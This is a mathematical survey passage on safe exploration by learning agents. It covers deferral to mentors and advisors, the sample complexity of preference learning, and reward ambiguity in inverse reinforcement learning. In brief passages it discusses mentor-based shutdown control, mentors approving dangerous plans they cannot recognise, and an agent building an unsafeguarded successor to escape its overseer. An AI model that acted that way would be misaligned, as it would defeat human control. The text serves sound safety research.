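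A child who wonders whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly may think it unlikely, but he can't settle the question without jumping. An asymptotically optimal agent has to settle such questions, because it is guaranteed to approach the best possible value in every computable environment. Suppose the agent carries out some plan n times in a recurring situation and then never again. Another computable environment behaves identically until attempt n + 1, which brings the maximum reward forever. The agent gets the same feedback in both environments, so it never makes that attempt in the second one either, and it stays below the best possible value there, which contradicts the guarantee. The agent must therefore carry out every computable plan infinitely many times in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

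If a plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it, the agent has at most a 5% chance of surviving 300 attempts and no chance of surviving endless attempts. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if it loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world normally has some means of destroying itself.

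The proof assumes that the true environment doesn't offer near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that already had this would have no reason to explore. The three best-known agents of this kind, posterior sampling, BayesExp and Inq (the randomly exploring agent from 2019), try everything even without that assumption. The conclusion is slightly weaker for posterior sampling and BayesExp, whose guarantees cover only average performance. Either the agent meets with disaster or its opportunities for disaster become rare.

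The theorem has no time limit, so an agent that rarely explores might survive for a very long time. It also doesn't apply to an agent that considers only a finite list of environments, because that agent can stop exploring once it has ruled out enough of them. But the theorem does mean that near-optimal performance in every computable environment is the wrong goal for an agent that could destroy itself.

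The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because AIXI can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues show when a simpler agent of the same type stops exploring, using an example with two actions. One action always gives a reward of 0.5, while the other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. At the start, the agent assigns a 25% chance to this step having already come and a 50% chance to it never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once raises the agent's expected reward per step from 0.50 to 0.59. But after a failed attempt at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that the change will never come. Another attempt would lower its expected reward to 0.46 or less, so it stops trying. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop exploring in a dangerous world.

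### Leaving exploration to a mentor

They also designed an agent, Mentee, that explores only by letting a mentor act in its place. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to defer. The rest of the time, it does whatever has the highest expected reward given its current beliefs. It starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor.

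Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid. Each cell had a 0.2 probability of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 per step forever. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than posterior sampling, BayesExp, Inq and its mentor. It deferred to the mentor on only 6.7% of steps. The other three learning agents explored until they fell into traps.

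The test suited Mentee well, because its mentor was never wrong about a trap and its initial beliefs made it cautious. Mentee started out treating an unknown cell as equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. A 25% chance of −30 per step lowers reward by 7.5 per step on average, while a dispenser adds at most 0.75. An agent with those beliefs has a strong reason to keep to cells that its mentor has shown are safe.

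With other beliefs, Mentee might enter a trap while acting on its own, and Cohen and colleagues say they have no guarantee of its overall safety. Mentee's performance guarantee doesn't rule out traps because, like MERL's mistake count, it is measured from the agent's current position.

### Delegating to an advisor who avoids traps

Kosoy obtained a stronger guarantee, in which the agent's regret is measured against the best strategy from the beginning, so the full loss from falling into a trap counts. The environment is a finite-state Markov decision process, and the agent has N hypotheses, each describing both how the environment responds and how the advisor (Kosoy's word for the mentor) behaves. At each step, the agent either acts itself or delegates to the advisor and sees what the advisor does.

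Kosoy assumes that the advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap, and that in every state it takes an optimal action with at least some small probability p. The advisor can be poor in other respects. For example, in a bandit problem, which has no traps, an advisor that chooses at random is good enough.

If the advisor sometimes takes an action in a given state, that action must be safe there. The agent uses this in the following way:

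1. It draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, and follows the best strategy for that hypothesis for a while.
2. Before each action, it checks all the remaining hypotheses. If the advisor might take this action under every one of them, the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs, and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

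The Heaven or Hell problem has two hypotheses, and under each the advisor takes the action that leads to Heaven. Neither action passes the check under both hypotheses, so the agent delegates and learns which hypothesis is true from the action the advisor takes.

In general, the agent delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so each delegation gives it at least on the order of η·p information. Its initial uncertainty is ln N, so it delegates at most about ln N/(η·p) times. Without the threshold, it would keep delegating because of hypotheses that were almost certainly false. But the threshold can also make the agent discard the true hypothesis, with a probability of up to η·(N − 1), and it may then enter a trap.

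Kosoy lowers η as the horizon grows. With an effective horizon of L steps, total regret is at most of order L^(3/4) and the number of delegations is of order L^(1/4). Ignoring constants, a horizon of a million steps gives an average loss of about 3% per step and 32 delegations.

The regret bound has large constants, though, including the factor (N⁶ · ln N · (1/p + A))^(1/4), where A is the number of actions. With ten hypotheses, two actions and p = 0.1, this factor is about 72. Even if all the other factors were 1, the bound would guarantee an average loss below 10% only for horizons longer than about 280 billion steps.

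### Why similarity is not enough

An agent can eventually ask a mentor about every state if there are finitely many. When states almost never recur, as in long conversations, it has to apply the mentor's advice to situations that are only similar to the ones it asked about.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, describe each situation s by n numbers, such as the size and density of a spot on an X-ray. Let m(s) be the mentor's action in situation s, and let μ(s, a) be the chance that action a avoids disaster there. They assume that, for some constant c and any two situations s and s′,

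|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ c · (distance between s and s′).

Local generalisation means that if a mentor's advice was safe for a 3 mm spot, the same advice is probably safe for a 3.1 mm spot.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that local generalisation isn't enough by itself. In their counterexample, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into many small sections. Each section has one safe action and one slightly risky one, and which action is safe varies independently between sections. The risk is zero at the edges of a section and highest in the middle, so local generalisation holds.

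Suppose there are 10,000 sections, c is 1, and the agent can ask 1,000 questions in a million steps. It learns nothing about at least 9,000 of the sections, and in those it chooses wrongly half the time. That makes about 450,000 wrong actions, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the agent has about a 0.001% chance of avoiding disaster, compared with 100% for the mentor. In general, if the share of steps on which an agent asks questions shrinks toward zero as the number of steps grows, then in some environment of this kind its chance of disaster approaches 100%, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

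The agent can succeed if the mentor's choices follow a learnable pattern. One sufficient condition is a finite Littlestone dimension d, which means that a learner told the right answer after every prediction can predict the mentor with at most d mistakes in total. A mentor who operates on every spot above some unknown size doesn't meet this condition, because an adversary can keep choosing spots ever closer to the cutoff. But this mentor is learnable if the spots are random enough that nobody can choose them exactly. The condition is then a finite VC dimension, which measures how many different patterns of answers the agent has to consider.

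### From few questions to low regret

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues proved that, under either condition, an agent can perform nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often, even if some mistakes are irreversible. This answered an open question from the 2024 paper, which had covered only how to avoid disaster. Each of the proof's three steps turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one. The calculations below assume a finite Littlestone dimension. The other condition adds logarithms and a term for how random the situations are.

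The easiest problem is predicting the mentor's actions when the mentor reveals the right answer at every step. To ask less often, the agent can ask at random on about k of its T steps and learn only from those. If it makes at most d mistakes on those k steps, it makes at most about d·T/k mistakes overall.

The next step limits how much risk each of those mistakes adds. Before taking its predicted action, the agent looks for a situation within distance r of the current one in which it asked for help and the mentor took that same action. If there is none, the agent asks for help and does what the mentor does. Any wrong action the agent takes without asking is therefore one the mentor took in a very similar situation, so by local generalisation it adds at most c·r to the risk of disaster. The total added risk is at most about c·r·d·T/k.

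The final step extends the guarantee from avoiding disaster to earning reward. A wrong action can lower the reward immediately or lead to worse states than the mentor would have reached. Plaut and colleagues separate these two losses by considering how much the mentor would earn in the states the agent visits. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers, never from rewards, so the bound on its risk holds for every possible definition of disaster at once. One such definition is reaching a state the mentor would not have reached. This has a small probability and reduces reward by at most 1 per step, so total regret is at most about T times the added risk.

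Regret here compares an agent and a mentor who start in the same state and then follow separate trajectories. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1.

Plaut and colleagues set k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and r = T^(−1/(n+1)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, the results are:

- wrong actions: T^(1/(2n+2))
- added risk of disaster: T^(−1/(2n+2))
- regret: T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

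With one dimension and a million steps, r is 0.001. The agent asks about 32,000 random questions and takes about 32 wrong actions, which add about 3% to its risk of disaster.

### What the exponent means

Dividing the regret by T gives an average loss of T^(−1/(2n+2)) per step. This goes to zero as T grows for every n, but extremely slowly when n is large.

| Dimensions (n) | Regret exponent | Average loss over a million steps | Steps until the average loss is 10% |
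|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.833 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 0.917 | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 0.955 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 0.995 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

At one action per second, a trillion steps take about 32,000 years, and 10²² steps take more than 20,000 times the age of the universe. Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as only barely sublinear when n is large.

The number of questions grows with the same power of T as the regret. Besides its k random questions, the agent has to ask in unfamiliar situations until its examples cover the space at distances of no more than r. That takes about (1/r)ⁿ = T^(n/(n+1)) questions, a number that grows more slowly than k. With ten dimensions, the agent would ask on about 53% of a million steps, and its guarantee would still allow an average loss of 53%. An agent that asked and obeyed at every step would have no regret.

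The 2024 paper had a larger exponent for questions, (4n+1)/(4n+2), which means asking about 10% of the time over a million steps with one dimension and 72% with ten. Plaut and colleagues simplified the newer exponents for readability, so they aren't the lowest that the proof allows. Setting k = T^(2n/(2n+1)) and r = T^(−2/(2n+1)) in their general formula would reduce both exponents to 2n/(2n+1). That lowers the average loss over a million steps from 3% to 1% with one dimension, but only from 53% to 52% with ten.

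These high exponents seem to come from the number of examples needed to cover a space with many dimensions, rather than from the traps. In 2012, Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same regret exponent for a similar problem in which the agent can recover from every error. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start, so it wouldn't have to cover the whole space with its own questions.

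The bound on questions also grows with the nth power of the width of the region the agent moves through, where n is the number of dimensions. With ten dimensions, doubling the width multiplies that part of the bound by 1,024. An agent that no longer needs its mentor in one setting may therefore need help again in another.

### When the mentor is wrong

Plaut and colleagues' guarantee holds even if the mentor is imperfect, but it only ensures that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster at each step has a 37% chance of getting through a million steps without one. For a 99% chance, the risk per step has to be about one in 100 million. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if no mentor is almost always safe in it.

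Kosoy's agent depends even more on its advisor, because it treats anything the advisor does as safe. If the advisor takes a dangerous action and no harm results, the agent will treat that action as safe and may repeat it many times.

A mentor may also have to take over in a situation it would never have got into itself. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) hands control to a mentor as soon as a specified warning event occurs, and the mentor can then take precautions or shut the agent down. The safety guarantee requires that the mentors never cause a "bad" event themselves. According to the paper, this requirement needs study because each mentor inherits the results of other strategies' actions. Even a careful mentor may be unable to avoid a bad event if it takes over too late.

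Experiments with imperfect experts have found further problems. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) compared methods that let a learning agent consult an existing controller, such as a hand-designed gait for a robot. Some tests used controllers made worse by bad tuning, biased actions or noisy observations. When the controller was badly tuned at deployment, performance collapsed for methods that rely on it early in training and then hand over to the agent. Another method did worse than learning with no expert at all, even when the expert was nearly as good as an agent could become by learning alone. These experiments measured performance on control tasks, not survival among traps, but they show that access to a competent expert doesn't guarantee a good result.

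### When similar situations carry different dangers

Plaut and colleagues describe an agent that has to measure exactly how far its present situation is from earlier ones. They compare this ability to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

Local generalisation can fail even when distances are exact. Two computer commands may differ by one character, yet one deletes a temporary folder and the other deletes everything. Plaut and colleagues reply that a good description would place two such cases far apart, and that the agent doesn't need to know this description as long as it can detect unfamiliar situations. That is true, but the detector must then be sensitive to exactly the differences that matter for safety, and in an environment with unknown traps, those differences are much of what the agent was supposed to learn.

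Without the assumption, every departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that this is impossible in general, even when the mentor's choices are learnable and the situations are random.

In practice, the agent may also have to decide when to ask for help without having practised with an expert. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for this case, in which the agent trains alone and then must decide, in changed environments, when to act and when to hand control to a costly expert.

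### Going beyond the mentor

An agent that only copies its mentor can't be expected to do much better than the mentor. Plaut and colleagues' agent ignores rewards, so it can improve on the mentor's choice only by accident. Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor by consistently choosing the best of the actions that the advisor sometimes takes, but it never deliberately tries an action that the advisor would always avoid, however good. Mentee can try such actions, but it has no guarantee of safety when it acts on its own.

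Alternatively, the agent could propose actions and the mentor could veto the dangerous ones. Cohen and colleagues agree that this is better if the mentor can recognise danger as it arises, because vetoing interferes less with a successful agent. But they expect that in complex environments a mentor will avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar. If an agent proposed such a sequence, the mentor might approve it without seeing the danger.

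A mentor who can take over at any time may still be too late. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* raises the possibility that an agent builds a successor without the same safeguards. The mentor might then be unable to stop the successor, even after shutting down the original agent.

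## An overseer who compares outcomes

The agents in the earlier sections had to learn how their environment works or what a mentor would do in it. An agent may also have to learn what someone wants. Suppose the assistant can write two answers to any question but doesn't know which its overseer would prefer. It can show the overseer both answers and ask which is better.

Developers of language models collect such comparisons for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between pairs of outputs, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

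### The Bradley-Terry model

People don't always make the same choice between the same two outputs. The usual model of their choices, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives every output a hidden reward r. If Δ = r(y₁) − r(y₂) is the difference in reward between two outputs, the overseer prefers y₁ with probability

P(y₁ over y₂) = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)).

When two answers have equal rewards, the overseer is equally likely to prefer either one. When their rewards differ by 1, the overseer prefers the higher-reward answer with probability 73%. Adding 10 to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons reveal only differences in reward. The agent could learn exactly how much better one answer is than another without learning whether the overseer is happy with either.

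When Δ is small, the probability is close to ½ + Δ/4. A difference of 0.2 therefore produces a vote of about 55% to 45%. If the agent asks n times and goes with the majority, Hoeffding's inequality limits its chance of error to exp(−2n(Δ/4)²), so it needs about

n = 8 · ln(1/δ)/Δ²

comparisons. This is the 1/Δ² law again. For δ = 5%, the exact probabilities give these counts:

| Difference in reward | Share preferring the better output | Comparisons |
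|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 11 |
| 1 | 73% | 28 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 100 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 600 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 2,400 |
| 0.02 | 50.5% | 60,000 |

Any method that has to work for differences of every size needs at least about 530 comparisons when the difference is 0.2. The answers must also be independent, so they can't all come from one person.

### How answers carry over to other prompts

An assistant that rarely sees the same question twice can't ask 600 times about each pair of answers. It needs the overseer's choices on some prompts to tell it something about others. A simple reward model does this by describing each prompt x and output y with d numbers, called features, and giving each feature a weight:

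r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_dφ_d(x, y).

Suppose two recipes differ only in length. The overseer's choice between them is evidence about the weight on length, and the same weight applies to answers about tax law. If the overseer likes short recipes but long tax advice, the model needs a separate length feature for each topic, so it has more weights to learn.

Each comparison gives evidence about only one combination of weights, so the agent needs at least d different comparisons to determine d weights. In a language model, the features are usually numbers from the network's last layer. Liu and colleagues list 768 of them for the smallest GPT-2 model, 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 12,288 for GPT-3.

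Zhao and Jun (2026) report in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that earlier guarantees typically allow an error of order d/√T after T comparisons, where d is the number of features. Reducing the error to ε then takes about d²/ε² comparisons, which is 1.7 billion for 4,096 features and ε = 0.1. Developers manage with far fewer, often hundreds of thousands, so the worst case is a poor forecast of how many comparisons an agent needs in practice.

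The choice of pairs matters too. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the number of comparisons needed depends both on the differences in reward and on how well the compared pairs connect with one another. Suppose the overseer compares recipe A with B, and C with D, but never compares A or B with C or D. Unless the recipes share features, the overseer can't rank A against C from these comparisons, however many it makes.

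### Why near-certain answers teach little

If the overseer prefers one output with probability p, one comparison provides p(1 − p) of Fisher information about the difference in reward. That is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.105 when p is 88%, and 0.018 when p is 98%, which corresponds to a reward difference of 4. Measuring a difference that large to a given precision therefore takes about 14 times as many comparisons as measuring one near zero.

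This is consistent with the table, where near-even pairs need the most comparisons, because the table counts the comparisons needed to learn which output is better. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) explains that a learned reward puts two outputs in the wrong order only when its error exceeds the difference between them. A rough estimate is therefore enough when the difference is 4, but a difference of 0.02 requires a very precise one.

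The agent learns the most when the overseer compares two outputs that have very different features but are hard to choose between. For example, the agent could show an accurate but rude answer next to a polite but vague one. The overseer's choice indicates how much accuracy they would give up for politeness, which is useful for many other prompts. If one answer is both more accurate and more polite, the agent can predict the choice and learns almost nothing from it.

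### Choosing which questions to ask

Zhao and Jun study an agent that must identify the preferred output in every pair from a fixed pool, with error probability δ. Under standard methods, the agent keeps asking about the pairs whose estimated differences are most uncertain. Zhao and Jun's agent stops asking about a pair once the plausible range for its difference excludes zero, even if that range is still wide.

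In their example, each pair depends on its own feature. Suppose there are 100 pairs, 99 with a difference of 1 and one with a difference of 0.1. The lower bound is about 24 comparisons for each easy pair and 2,100 for the close one, or 4,500 in total. An agent that asks about all the pairs equally often needs at least 212,000. In general, with d pairs and a smallest difference of ε, asking more often about the closer pairs reduces the number of comparisons needed from order d/ε² to order d + 1/ε², ignoring logarithms. Close rivals contributed most to the hardness H in the bandit problem for the same reason.

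When pairs share features, each answer also provides evidence about other pairs. Zhao and Jun measure the difficulty of the whole problem by

ρ\* = min over λ of max over pairs z of V_λ(z)/Δ(z)².

Here λ gives each pair's share of the questions, and V_λ(z)/N is roughly the variance of the estimated difference for pair z after N questions. The best λ makes the hardest remaining pair as easy as possible.

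Their method needs on the order of ρ\* comparisons, times logarithmic factors, plus terms that don't depend on how close the pairs are. They also prove that every method needs at least 8κ · ρ\* · ln(1/(2.4δ)) comparisons, where κ is the value of p(1 − p) for the most one-sided vote in the pool. If no difference exceeds 2, the factor 8κ is at least 0.84, so the two bounds scale together. If differences can reach 5, 8κ may be only 0.05, and the gap between the bounds can be wide.

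The guarantee assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the overseer's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and that no pair is tied. The agent must also know in advance how one-sided the votes can be. At the end, it repeats all the questions from its main rounds because the statistical bound doesn't hold for questions it chose based on earlier answers.

The terms that don't depend on close pairs can be very large. With 4,096 features, 10,000 pairs and δ = 5%, the formula for the initial round of questions gives more than 500 billion comparisons. Zhao and Jun therefore tested a modified version of this method on artificial data with 15 features and 100 pairs. At both about 10,000 and about 20,000 comparisons, it had settled more pairs than any of five alternatives, including random questions. The alternative that always asked about the pair that looked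 closest did much worse than the other methods, because the close pairs all tested nearly the same combination of weights and it neglected other combinations.

For real data, Zhao and Jun used a simpler rule that picks the pair whose plausible range has furthest to shrink before it excludes zero. They tested it on Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Reward models trained using this rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than those trained using the five alternatives. They were also better at picking one of eight answers to a new prompt, according to two other reward models, though some of these differences were within the margin of error.

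In a larger test, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) trained a language model with 9 billion parameters. The method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match standard training on 200,000, and the paper extrapolates that a million would match standard training on a billion. The gain comes partly from choosing informative pairs and partly from updating the model continually, so that the comparisons concern its current answers. The overseer was another reward model, whose simulated choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

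Choosing questions carefully may help less when humans answer them. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several methods on simulated control tasks. When a program always preferred the run with the higher true reward, the paper's question-choosing method matched or beat the others on most tasks. But no method learned better by choosing its questions than by asking at random when the labels came from crowd workers.

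### The alignment dimension

Weighted features are only one way for preferences to carry over between prompts. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026), Hanneke, Wang and Xu ask which sets of possible rewards an agent can learn from at all.

In this model, every answer to a prompt is either good or bad. The agent has a possibly infinite list of reward functions that includes the true one. An existing language model writes k answers to each prompt, and each answer is good with probability at least q. During training, the overseer marks the answers to m prompts without error. The agent must then pick a good answer from k answers to a new prompt, with at most an ε chance of failure.

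The alignment dimension D is the largest number of answer pairs for which every combination of verdicts is possible. There are 2^D ways to choose a winner in each of the D pairs, and for each way the list must contain a reward function that makes all the chosen winners good and all the losers bad. The agent therefore learns nothing about some of these pairs from the overseer's verdicts on the others.

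Suppose every answer is either short or long, and the overseer accepts only one kind. If the overseer's preference is the same for all prompts, D is 1. If it can vary independently across 20 topics, D is 20, and if it can do so across infinitely many prompts, D is infinite.

D can be small even when the agent can't learn the whole reward function. Suppose the overseer always accepts a plain answer and accepts a joke only on certain prompts, which follow no pattern. The agent can't learn where jokes are welcome, but D is 0 because no pair has a good joke and a bad plain answer. The agent needs no feedback to choose the plain answer whenever there is one. An agent that instead picks any reward function consistent with its data may wrongly assume a joke is good on a new prompt and choose it.

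Hanneke and colleagues prove that a list is learnable exactly when D is finite. It is then enough to have k ≥ ln(2/ε)/q answers per prompt and a number of training prompts of order

(k²/ε) · (D · ln²(Dk/ε) + ln(1/δ)),

with 1 in place of D if D is 0. For q = ½, ε = δ = 0.05 and the 20 topics, k is 8. Without the squared logarithm and the unspecified constant, the formula gives about 29,000 prompts, and the logarithm raises this to 1.7 million. An agent that knew the topics would need just one verdict on a short or long answer in each, so the bound is very loose here.

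The method first learns to tell the good answer from the bad one in a mixed pair. For a new prompt, it compares all the candidates with each other and chooses the one with the most wins. If B of the candidates are bad and the comparisons are right, every good answer beats all B of them and a bad answer beats at most the other B − 1, so the winner is good. Any of the 28 comparisons among eight candidates could go wrong, so each must be very reliable, which is where the factor k² comes from.

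If D is infinite, no finite amount of training is enough. Suppose the agent trains on 1,000 prompts with eight answers each. Because D is infinite, there are 256,000 pairs whose verdicts can come out in any combination. Suppose a coin toss decides which answer in each pair is good, and the language model draws its answers at random from all the pairs. Training reveals the verdicts on at most 8,000 pairs. With probability at least 75%, all eight answers to a new prompt come from the other pairs, and the agent's choice is then bad half the time. The agent therefore fails at least 37.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% for a random choice. The same construction works for any larger amount of training, with a larger set of pairs.

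This result covers error-free verdicts of good or bad. Hanneke and colleagues leave noisy comparisons between graded rewards as an open problem.

### Learning from imperfect proxies

An overseer may be unable to express the true goal as a reward function. For this case, *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes a framework called Aligned-PAC, which replaces the single goal with a large collection of proxies, each capturing one requirement. A proxy consists of a loss function ℓ, a distribution 𝒟 of situations and a threshold τ, the highest acceptable average loss. For a self-driving car, one proxy might measure how closely the car imitates human drivers on ordinary roads, and another how often it collides in hazardous situations.

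The agent sees n proxies drawn at random from the collection 𝒯 and looks for a strategy h that rarely violates a requirement, including those it hasn't seen. It tries to minimise

P[average of ℓ(h, x) over situations x from 𝒟 > τ],

where the probability is over proxies drawn from 𝒯. Because each proxy has its own threshold, smoother driving on ordinary roads can't make up for collisions.

Proxy complexity is the number of proxies an agent must see before success on them carries over to the rest. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave its general value open, but note that simple bounds exist for a finite list of strategies if the agent can measure each average loss exactly. With a million strategies, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 3,500 proxies for ε = δ = 0.05. Every strategy's violation rate on the proxies the agent has seen is then probably within five percentage points of its true rate.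 Such bounds are usually too loose to be useful for large neural networks.

The results for testing a finished model are firmer. Suppose a tester draws 120 new proxies, tries the model in 35 situations from each, and accepts it only if its average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, stays within the threshold on all 120. A model that exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 5% of proxies has at most a 5% chance of passing. Testing 35 situations detects each such violation with probability at least one half, so the model has at least a 2.5% chance of failing on each proxy drawn. Its chance of passing all 120 is therefore at most 0.975¹²⁰, which is just under 5%.

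The number of proxies in this test grows as 1/ε. Measuring how much worse a model does on new requirements than on its training requirements takes on the order of 1/ε² proxies, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can do better in general. Their simplest procedure uses about 14,000 new proxies for an accuracy of 0.05. With either test, a developer who changes the model in response to the results needs new proxies for the next test.

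All these guarantees depend on the collection of proxies. If nobody has written a requirement about cyclists, a car can pass every test and still be dangerous to them. Adding many near-duplicates of one requirement makes the collection larger but not more complete.

### What these results assume about the overseer

The bounds assume that the overseer's preferences stay fixed while the comparisons are collected, which takes a month for 600 comparisons at 20 a day. They also assume that all raters share the same preferences. Suppose half of the raters choose output A over output B 90% of the time, and the other half choose B 90% of the time. The votes split evenly, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the outputs equal scores, although every rater prefers one of them. Liu and colleagues argue that researchers must first decide whether to estimate an average preference, a group's preference or an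 individual's preference.

The overseer must also answer honestly and with some care. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) multiplies the difference in reward between two outcomes by the rater's level of attention. If attention is 0.2, a rater comparing outcomes whose rewards differ by 1 picks the better one 55% of the time, and detecting the difference takes 600 comparisons instead of 28. If attention can be arbitrarily low, no finite number of comparisons is enough for every rater. Biased answers are worse, because collecting more of them can make the agent more confident in the wrong reward.

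Finally, the true reward must be among those the agent considers. Pukdee and colleagues show that when no Bradley-Terry reward fits the overseer's choices, training finds the closest fit, giving more weight to the pairs that appear more often. Suppose the overseer prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. If the three pairs appear equally often, the best fit gives all three outputs the same reward. If the agent never asks the overseer to compare A and C, the best fit predicts that the overseer will choose A over C 84% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. More comparisons of the other two pairs will make this prediction more precise but won't correct it.

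## Feedback that cannot separate two intentions

Suppose the assistant watches its overseer work instead of asking for comparisons. The overseer saves every document to the office server, never to a cloud service or a laptop. Perhaps the overseer wants every document to have a backup, or perhaps no document may leave the building. These rewards fit the two explanations:

| Where the document goes | Reward if backups matter | Reward if secrecy matters |
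|---|---|---|
| Server | 1 | 1 |
| Cloud | 0.9 | 0 |
| Laptop | 0 | 0.9 |

The server is the best choice in both columns, so the assistant sees the same behaviour whichever intention is true. If the server breaks down, an assistant that has guessed the wrong intention loses 0.9 on every document.

Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. If the overseer always acts optimally, the first document shows that the server's reward is at least as high as the other two, and later documents add no information. If the three rewards could be anything between −1 and 1, a third of all combinations meet that condition, and half of those rank the cloud above the laptop. A reward that is the same everywhere also fits, because it makes every action optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) finds that constant rewards also remain possible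 when the agent learns from several imperfect demonstrators.

An overseer who sometimes made mistakes would reveal more about their intention. If the overseer chose by a three-way version of the Bradley-Terry formula and cared about backups, 40% of documents would go to the cloud and 16% to the laptop. If the overseer cared about secrecy instead, these percentages would be reversed. The assistant could then tell the two intentions apart after about a dozen documents.

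### Moving rewards between steps

Mistakes don't remove the ambiguity in tasks with several steps. Suppose a courier can leave a room by door 1, which opens into a hall, or door 2, which opens onto the street. The true reward is 1 for using door 1 and 0 for everything else. If we subtract 5 from the reward for door 1 and add 5 for leaving the hall, door 1 still earns 1 in total, so the courier behaves exactly as before.

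The general form of this change, called potential shaping, is

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ · (average of Φ over the next state),

where γ is the discount factor and Φ can be any function of the state. The additions cancel along every path except for the value of Φ at the start, which no action can change. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), no amount of data about the overseer's behaviour in one environment can rule these changes out. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the rewards in situations the overseer never visits are also undetermined.

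Shaping does no harm while the environment stays the same. But if builders reroute door 1 to open onto the street, the true reward for using it is still 1, while the altered reward is −4. An agent that has learned the altered reward would switch to door 2.

### Estimating the set of compatible rewards

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask the agent to estimate the whole set of compatible rewards instead of picking one. For an optimal overseer, every reward in the set has the form

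r_t(s, a) = V_t(s) − Σ P_t(s′ | s, a) · V_{t+1}(s′) − c_t(s, a).

Here V_t(s) can be any value for state s at step t. The penalty c_t(s, a) can be any non-negative number if the overseer never takes action a there, and is zero otherwise. The only restriction is that rewards stay between −1 and 1.

The estimate is accurate if every compatible reward has a counterpart in the estimated set that differs from it by at most ε at every state, action and step, and the reverse is also true. Metelli and colleagues proved that in the worst case any method needs at least on the order of

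(L³·S·A/ε²) · (ln(1/δ) + S)

observations, each showing where one action leads from one state. If the probabilities stay fixed during an episode, L² replaces L³. Trying every action in every state equally often matches these rates, apart from logarithms.

The theorem assumes that the agent already knows the overseer's strategy, so it uses all these observations to learn the environment. The extra S arises because the agent doesn't know what the overseer values. If it knew the reward, it would need to estimate only the average future reward after each action. Here any next state might matter, so it has to estimate the probability of each one.

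With 18 states, two actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1%, the lower bound is about 166,000 observations, while the guarantee for equal sampling requires about 57 billion. Because these figures are so far apart, the theorem is a better guide to how the number of observations needed grows than to the number itself.

A small error about the environment can also reverse the inferred intention. Suppose the overseer prefers an action that produces outcome G 51% of the time to one that produces it 50% of the time. If reward depends only on the outcome, the overseer must value G at least as much as the alternative. An agent that estimates the 51% as 49% will conclude the opposite. Metelli and colleagues use a similar example to show that the set of rewards consistent with the observed behavior can change abruptly when rewards depend only on the state.

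An agent that knows the set exactly still doesn't know which reward in it is the true one. In the server example, it knows the set after one document. Metelli and colleagues leave open how their guarantee applies to a single reward chosen from the set. One common rule picks the reward under which the overseer's behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Here that rule would give the server 1 and both the cloud and the laptop −1, so the assistant would have no preference between the cloud and the laptop when the server failed.

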